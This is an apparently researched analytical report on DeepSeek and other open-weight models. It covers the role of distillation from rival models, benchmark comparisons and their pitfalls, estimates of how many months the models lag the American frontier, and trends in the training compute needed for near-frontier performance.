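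This kind of help hardly affects the published costs. Running R1-Zero takes the same number of GPU-hours whether or not someone else has shown that the method works. The saving is in the experiments a follower can skip, which DeepSeek's figures never included. The saving also seems limited, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI, both followers, still spend several times as much on research compute as on final runs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their methods. Sun thinks almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 may have drawn on R1 in some way.

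### How much a rival's outputs could save

The direct cost of a rival's outputs would have been small. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, a set of examples as large as all of R1's fine-tuning data would have cost about $258,000. That is more than the $202,000 DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, its own source of reasoning examples. The three agencies are right that V3's published cost of $5.6 million excludes any such purchase, but including it would add less than 5%. The price per token doesn't measure how much computation the student model avoids because the teacher model already exists.

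Epoch AI tried to estimate that from several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Apparent saving |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 models distilled from R1, on MATH | Hundreds of times less pretraining compute, or more |
| The same models, on GPQA Diamond | Several times less pretraining compute |
| Olmo 3, compared with the best open models of its size | 6 times fewer training tokens |
| OpenAI's "mini" models, compared with the full versions | Probably several times fewer parameters |

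The mathematics result shows that a single test can mislead. Olmo 3's sixfold saving is an upper limit, because its developers also changed other things. The mini models seem close to their teachers in general use, with human voters preferring GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but they are worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that using rivals' outputs narrows a tenfold gap in compute by several times without closing it. In an April 2026 memo accusing China of distillation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly wrote that the resulting products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International.

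Training V3 took an eleventh of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's tests on smaller models suggest that the mixture-of-experts design alone cuts compute by a factor of about two and a half. Better data, other design changes and any help from rivals' models would explain the remaining factor of roughly four. Outputs copied from those models could account for part of it, but there is no direct evidence that they did, and DeepSeek denies using synthetic text in pretraining.

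The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. Interconnects called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible for a new model, but considered the 16 million or so by Moonshot and MiniMax substantial. It estimated that those 16 million came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below R1's entire fine-tuning set. Grading requests are probably much shorter, so the true total is likely lower. Still, s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones could make a difference in post-training.

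Even 400 billion tokens would be under 3% of the text V3 trained on, so copied outputs are more plausible as a shortcut in post-training than as a replacement for pretraining. However, Microsoft's Phi-4 achieved good results by training on a similar amount of synthetic text many times over.

### Followers without a leader

The three US agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that frontier models' outputs are an efficient way to start reasoning training, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it much. Interconnects gives a technical reason to doubt the agencies' view. Most of the computation in large-scale reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Anthropic replies,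 in effect, that its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Both claims can be true if copied examples provide a good start and reinforcement learning produces the remaining gains.

DeepSeek could probably have reached R1's level in mathematics without collecting anything from OpenAI, since R1-Zero nearly reached it. It is less likely that DeepSeek would have done so by January 2025 without o1's example. The length of the delay is a guess, but months seem more plausible than many years, because DeepSeek already had the algorithm and was building the base model anyway.

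Epoch AI argues that copying a rival's methods or outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that it would need new ideas of its own to get ahead. But a model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes beat it, as Phi-4 did on some tests. Lambert believes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook the larger Opus partly by learning from it. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models could pass American ones in this way.

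A leading developer can also stop selling access to its models. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Followers would then have to rely on older models or on each other's. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects developers to use open-weight models as teachers more often, because the best are now strong enough and are easier to modify. Some of those teachers may themselves have been trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, which would make it even harder to tell how much of a cheap model's ability depended on another developer's spending.

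## How close the models came to the frontier

Whatever V3 and R1 owed to other companies' models, they came closest to the American ones in mathematics and competitive programming. They were further behind in factual knowledge and in work on existing software. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent except for the Codeforces rating:

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
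| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 759 | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
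| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 and o1 scored almost the same in mathematics and programming contests, but o1 led by 17 points on SimpleQA and by 8 on Aider Polyglot. DeepSeek gives scores for both models on ten tests, and each model scored higher on five. R1's largest lead was only 2.5 points, so "on par" is a fair description of the tests where R1 led but too generous for some of those where it trailed.

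V3 was far ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in competition mathematics. Sonnet did better in science, and GPT-4o did better on factual knowledge. Although Sonnet is not a reasoning model, it beat R1 and o1 as well as V3 on SWE-bench Verified. This fits Amodei's remark that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding.

DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself, but it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. The two companies may have used different prompts and settings, so a difference of a point or two means little. Half of the twenty tests in DeepSeek's comparison have no score for o1.

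### Why developers' tables flatter their models

A developer chooses which test results to publish, and that choice can change how its model appears to compare with others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows V3 trailing GPT-4o by 13 points on SimpleQA and leading it by 5.5 points on a Chinese test of the same kind. DeepSeek published both results, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of V3's factual knowledge.

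Test questions also leak into training data because people discuss them online. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or word pieces with a test question or its solution. This filter misses paraphrases, and DeepSeek accepts that tests published before 2024 may be contaminated. V3's training text runs to July 2024, months after the AIME 2024 competition, so it could also include reworded solutions to those problems. The mathematics questions used to train R1 carried less risk of contamination because all came from competitions held before 2023.

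Training on one kind of problem raises scores mostly on tests of that kind. R1-Zero, which trained only on checkable questions, beat V3 in programming contests but solved only 12.2% of the Aider Polyglot tasks, while V3 solved 49.6%. During R1's first round of reinforcement learning, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its score on Arena-Hard, which tests difficult user requests, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

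Arena-Hard later became a training target, or close to one. DeepSeek trained a grader for helpfulness on pairs of answers that V3 had compared using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The last stage of R1's training used this grader and raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 75.6% to 92.3%. R1 probably became more helpful, but the test is too similar to the training to measure by how much.

### Tests the models could not have memorised

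The best check on contamination is a test written after training. The AIME 2025 competition took place in February 2025, after R1's release. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. The two had been level on the 2024 problems. Contamination could explain why R1 fell behind, but the five-point gap is only about one and a half problems out of 30, so memorisation can explain at most a small part of R1's ability in mathematics.

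V3 also kept its lead in mathematics on newer problems. DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad for secondary schools, which took place after V3's training text was collected. V3 scored 43.2%, compared with 13.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.8% for GPT-4o. The competition is Chinese, which may have helped V3, but the margin is too large for that to explain all of it.

In programming, V3's lead over Sonnet was much less secure. LiveCodeBench collects new problems continuously, and DeepSeek used a different range of dates in each of its two reports. On problems from August to November 2024, V3 beat Sonnet by 40.5% to 36.3%. When DeepSeek extended the range to January 2025, Sonnet led by 38.9% to 36.2%. Both ranges begin after V3's training text ends, so V3 probably hadn't seen the earlier problems in training, and the reversal may be chance. It shows that a four-point lead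 on such a test is weak evidence that one model is better.

On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the ranking that corrects for answer length and formatting. These votes are independent of DeepSeek, but they measure which answers people prefer, and most people don't ask questions hard enough to separate the best models.

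The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, found larger gaps when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, then DeepSeek's best model.

### How many months behind

A difference in scores is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into a capability lag, the time since the frontier first reached a model's level. The result depends on which models and dates they compare.

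Amodei compared the training dates of V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put the gap at 7 to 10 months. Their release dates are only six months apart, with Sonnet released in June 2024 and V3 in December. Training dates are better for comparing the developers' progress, but outsiders usually don't know them.

A reply on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, objects that the Sonnet that excelled at coding was a newer version. Anthropic released that version in October 2024, only two months before V3, and DeepSeek used it in its comparisons. The objection is reasonable, since a comparison shouldn't combine the older version's training date with the newer version's abilities. But Amodei said only that V3 was close to the older models, so the time between V3 and a model it fully matched could be longer than his figure.

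*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind closed models. It compares models on an index that combines many tests, and counts the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as R1 to the release of R1's weights. Counting back 130 days from R1's release gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI previewed o1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a similar but less exact answer. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI scored R1 at 139.3. Its later table lists o1-mini, from September 2024, at 136.6 and the full o1, from 17 December, at 142.7. The frontier therefore passed R1's level between one and four months before R1 came out, and linear interpolation between the two OpenAI models gives a lag of about three months. R1 also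 scores slightly below o1, as its weaker results on facts and code editing would suggest.

OpenAI had announced the stronger o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, so even if R1 had fully matched o1, it would still have been behind OpenAI's best model. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 7.4 points higher than R1. That is roughly six months of progress, since the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But customers couldn't use o3 until April, so for three months R1 was close to the best model they could buy.

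Chinese developers took much longer to catch up with o3 than with o1. An updated R1 came within a point of o1's score in May 2025, five months after the full o1 came out. The first Chinese model to score higher than o3 was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement.

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, so the average partly reflects a period before V3 existed. Epoch AI counts two models as equal if their scores are within a point of each other, which shortens some of the lags because a model can catch up with a slightly lower score.

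### DeepSeek-V4: two months, four or eight

DeepSeek's own report on V4 puts the model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. CAISI arrived at about 8 months in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) (CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency). It tested V4-Pro in April 2026, so its results are for an earlier version than the one DeepSeek released in August. These are seven of its nine tests, with scores in percent:

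| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

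V4-Pro was within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the last four tests and more than 30 points behind on the first three. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are not public, so developers could hardly have trained on them. DeepSeek's report left out the three tests on which V4-Pro did worst. CAISI judged that V4-Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, on the tests DeepSeek did report. DeepSeek's own estimate that V4-Pro was 3 to 6 months behind was therefore more modest than its reported results suggested.

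To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model i an ability θᵢ and every task j a difficulty δⱼ, and picks the values that best fit all the results:

probability that model i solves task j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4-Pro scored closest to GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models also put the gap at roughly eight months.

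The weighting affects this result. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, two of which, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each for V4-Pro. Those two tests and PortBench, the three on which V4-Pro did worst, made up half the weight, while three mathematics tests shared one fifth. But the weighting is defensible, because the best models score between 92% and 100% in mathematics, so such tests can no longer reveal much of a gap.

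CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't check results on tests it hasn't published. However, it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, which makes it unlikely that a faulty setup lowered V4-Pro's scores on other tests. The hacking score is the least certain, since CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

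V4-Pro was good value for its ability. NIST compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability that did not cost much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4-Pro was cheaper in five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, half of CAISI's estimate for the same period. The gap in ability was 8 points, which would have taken the frontier almost seven months to cover at its usual 14 points a year, but the frontier was rising faster than that. It rose nearly 10 points in little more than five months, from GPT-5.1's 149.7 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4 in April 2026.

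A lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders speed up, even if the followers come no closer in ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at three months and 7 points. Open-weight models did not appear to be catching up on either measure over the following half year.

### Open-weight models in the second half of 2026

DeepSeek no longer sets the pace among open-weight developers. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and followed it with K3.1 Pro in the autumn. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, is the strongest open-weight model on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. Estimates of their lags differ by a factor of more than four:

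| Model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest and longest estimates for Kimi K3 both come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a newsletter written just after the announcement. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is particularly good at programming. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to hard mathematics, where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The 5.3-month estimate uses a score that scaling01 calculated from a few early results, so it could easily be off by a month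 or more.

Moonshot's own results have the same selection problem as DeepSeek's. It published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released a week earlier, on 19 of them. But 24 of the 35 covered image understanding or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long texts. scaling01 concluded that K3 was comparable to the American frontier in programming but not overall.

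The three-month figure for K3 and the two-month figure for K3.1 Pro come from Raschka, who chose the Progress Index because the Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise think it is a mistake to measure models of every period with one fixed set of tests. A set from 2024 would show almost no gap today, because all the leading models would score close to 100%.

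These lags also change from day to day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The four-month lag in the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* comes from a Mozilla report. Two such headlines may differ by a month only because the writers counted on different days.

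Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity than most general indexes show, and cybersecurity was also V4-Pro's weakest subject in CAISI's tests. A general index can hide this weakness because strong results in mathematics and programming offset it.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders had the followers' present ability. The followers may take longer than that to reach the leaders' present ability. In July, for example, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, until March 2027. That 11-month wait is twice as long as K3's backward-looking lag on the same index. The forecast may prove too pessimistic, because K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index in November, and scaling01 had rated the earlier Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview.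 However, K3 had also done better on the Progress Index than on Epoch AI's index.

The estimates also compare only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies may have private models too, so it is unclear how much this changes the gap, but the companies with the most advanced models probably have more reason to hold them back.

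Useful work is harder to compare than test scores. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its revenue. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, since DeepSeek was running about 1,800 GPUs to serve users within weeks of the release. But it fits R1's results, because R1 did best on contest problems with a single right answer and less well on the software work that companies pay for.

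## How much compute near-frontier performance takes

On most general measures, V3 and R1 were a few months behind the best American models. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and R1's further training added about 5% to V3's GPU-hours, by DeepSeek's figures. Whether this total was remarkably small depends on how much compute the leading models had used, and on how much less was needed to match their ability by the time DeepSeek did so.

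### The models on one scale

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The table compares some of them with DeepSeek's models. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok models.

| Model | Released | Operations | Multiple of V3 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 (preview) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 | Parameters and tokens |
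| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 | Chips and training time |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11 | Test scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | Test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | Parameters and tokens |
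| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 46 | Guess from earlier models |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6 to 2 × 10²⁶ | 20 to 60 | Test scores, or a multiple of GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 140 | Chips, time and company statements |

The compute figures for DeepSeek's models and Llama are the most reliable, because the developers published the information needed to calculate them. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are much less reliable. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating compute to test scores for models whose compute is known, then used it to estimate the compute of other models from their scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

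The method is also poorly suited to judging efficiency, because it overestimates the compute used by efficient models. It gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Sonnet's figure could be too high for the same reason. Amodei's remark that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars allows a separate check. At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed V3's chips achieved, $20 million to $50 million would buy 1.2 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 4 to 9 times V3's pretraining compute.

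Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about sixty. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations from the model's scores. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶. LifeArchitect.ai's estimates imply about 4 × 10²⁷, which is hard to believe. At DeepSeek-V3's speed per GPU, the chips and training times that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated GPT-4.5's cost would give between 1.1 and 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations. tmychow's figure fits that range best.

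Compute figures for the frontier models of 2026 are mostly guesses, because the leading American developers don't publish parameter or token counts. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations by April 2026 and over 4 × 10²⁷ by November. Informal guesses for the largest models of mid-2026 are somewhat lower, at around 1.3 × 10²⁷, or 400 times V3's compute.

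The hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At V3's speed per GPU, it could perform 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, or repeat V3's whole pretraining in under four hours.

The compute of the largest training run is a poor measure of what frontier performance requires, because the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

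DeepSeek's own compute has grown slowly by comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is three times V3's compute and less than half of GPT-4's. At V3's speed and price it would cost about $16 million. The figure leaves out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into one.

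CAISI found that V4-Pro's abilities were closest to those of GPT-5, which SemiAnalysis believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o's base model. If so, and if Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4o is about right, V4-Pro's pretraining took a quarter as much compute as GPT-5's. It is not known how the two compare once post-training is included.

V4-Flash, the smaller model, took less compute to train than V3. DeepSeek rates it about level with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests when it can generate enough tokens before answering. It does worse than V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. The compute needed to get near the frontier therefore depends a good deal on the ability, and reasoning seems to be one of the abilities that need less.

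### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Training to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so a follower ought to spend less than the leader did. Amodei used this to argue that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. The calculation has three inputs:

expected saving = (yearly fall in cost)^(years between the models) × (allowance for lower quality)

He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also guessed that the American companies could have made a model as good as V3, which was worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o, for half of what those two cost. Combined over a full year, these estimates make it entirely normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models.

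By Amodei's own dates, however, only 7 to 10 months separated the training of Sonnet and V3. The table shows the expected saving for different intervals and rates, keeping the factor of two for quality:

| Yearly fall in cost | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 3-fold | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 4-fold | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 6-fold | 5.7 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
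| 9-fold | 7.2 | 12.5 | 18.0 |

V3 was 3.6 times cheaper than Sonnet if Sonnet cost $20 million, and 9 times cheaper if it cost $50 million. Assuming costs fell at a rate of fourfold a year for 7 to 10 months, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and beat the trend if Sonnet cost more. Amodei knew the real figure and wrote that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". Given the eightfold saving he expected, that implies Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million.

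Amodei's fourfold annual rate is a guess. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut the compute required 1.68-fold a year. His higher number allows for faster progress since then, better hardware and more efficient use of it. It therefore describes the fall in dollar cost, and the number of operations required should fall more slowly. At 1.7-fold a year, V3 would have cost less than the trend predicts even if Sonnet had cost only $20 million.

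The factor of two for quality matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. Amodei called it generous to DeepSeek. But V3 was far better than Sonnet at competition mathematics and worse at fixing real software, so someone who cares mainly about mathematics might make no allowance for quality. The expected saving would then be a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2, and V3 would be ahead of the trend at any plausible cost for Sonnet. Epoch AI's view was closer to Amodei's, and its best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in the efficiency of its methods.

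DeepSeek-V3 took about a twelfth as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B. It appeared five months later and scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. If the compute needed for a given performance falls fourfold a year, it would fall less than twofold in five months. DeepSeek was therefore far ahead of Meta in compute efficiency, but probably about level with Anthropic. Much of the surprise in January 2025 may have come from treating Llama, the only large American model with published GPU-hours, as representative of all American models.

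### How fast the requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the yearly fall instead of guessing it. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score for each model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

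ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama, each with four sizes trained in the same way, so that the sizes differed only in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

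The range around that six is 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, since the first two Llama generations give a yearly fall of about fourfold or fivefold and the third gives twentyfold. Among the models with the most efficient methods, which aren't always the most capable, the central estimate is ninefold and the range is 3 to 40. Amodei's guess of four is well inside both ranges, but so are rates at which V3's compute use would be ordinary or even high.

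The same scale gives a rough idea of how much Amodei's factor of two matters. Halving the compute lowers ability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12. This is a small difference in quality, less than the 0.16 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained between its June and October 2024 versions.

It also allows a comparison between V3 and GPT-4, whose compute is better known than Sonnet's. GPT-4o scores 0.17 higher than GPT-4, a gain equivalent to using 2.75 times the compute. If V3 was about as capable as GPT-4o, reaching that level with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 18 times what V3 used. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the compute required fell about fivefold a year. Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it fell 3.4-fold a year. On this comparison, V3 was close to Amodei's trend.

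Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took a different route. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y ÷ (1 − y)). Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures one company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to one model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July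 2024, had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or 7.5.

Over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods, that is about 3.5-fold a year, again close to Amodei's guess. But the equation already gives the middle period, which ended in June 2024, a value of 0.70. By this measure, all the shared progress had happened by the end of that period, so the study gives little support to a steady yearly rate. The data are also less independent than the count of 809 models suggests, because 770 of them are built on 211 base models.

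### Why the rate depends on scale

Both studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute whether the model is large or small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training many small models, removing one improvement at a time. Most single changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make a model 21.7 times as efficient as one with the older design, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient.

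Even with generous allowances for better data and untested improvements, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain in compute efficiency of less than 100-fold. An earlier study of published models had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that save more compute as models grow. One was the move from the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which all the models in this comparison use. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of prediction accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. At about 10²² operations, the scale of typical notable models in 2023, the extrapolated saving is 352-fold.

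The other change was the move to the compute-optimal balance of parameters and training text, which reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total reduction to a factor of about 3,400. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only a factor of 20.

If that is right, no single yearly rate of progress applies to every developer, and those with a lot of compute gain the most from new methods. DeepSeek is a large developer by this measure, since V3's training run was some 250 times the size of the 2023 reference point. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues credit the mixture-of-experts design with a constant twofold reduction in compute over an ordinary Transformer. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no yearly progress when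 compared with ordinary Transformers, but 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. DeepSeek measured its own reduction from this design at about two and a half times, which would likewise be a one-time gain.

These results are a long extrapolation from small models. The largest in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and V3 uses over a thousand times as many on each token. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data or reinforcement learning, and they covered no methods developed after 2023.

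### How much of frontier progress is compute

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to the amount of compute used. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of their last. Compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, and better methods would have raised them further, but GPT-4.5 did less well than expected for its compute, which lowered them by 1.3.

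Ho and colleagues' numbers suggest a much more even split. The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year, and better methods accounted for about 0.3 of that, slightly more than half.

Much of the disagreement comes from the compute figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues use 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the very high estimate from LifeArchitect.ai. With tmychow's estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ and the rest of the equation unchanged, compute explains 1.9 of the 2.5, or about three quarters. With Epoch AI's figure, it explains 60%. The lower figures also remove most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency, which agrees with tmychow's finding that the model did at least as well as expected from the Llama 3 models.

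Mertens and colleagues knew that these outside estimates were doubtful, so they repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period, and compute still appeared to explain most of the progress. But they seem to have counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. Their compute figure for V3, 10²⁵·⁸ operations, is eighteen times too high. The log-odds rose by about 1.8 between Llama 2 70B and V3, and they attribute 1.5 of this to compute. With V3's actual compute, that falls to 0.5, little more than a quarter of the rise. This correction is rough because fixing every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the slope of 0.79.

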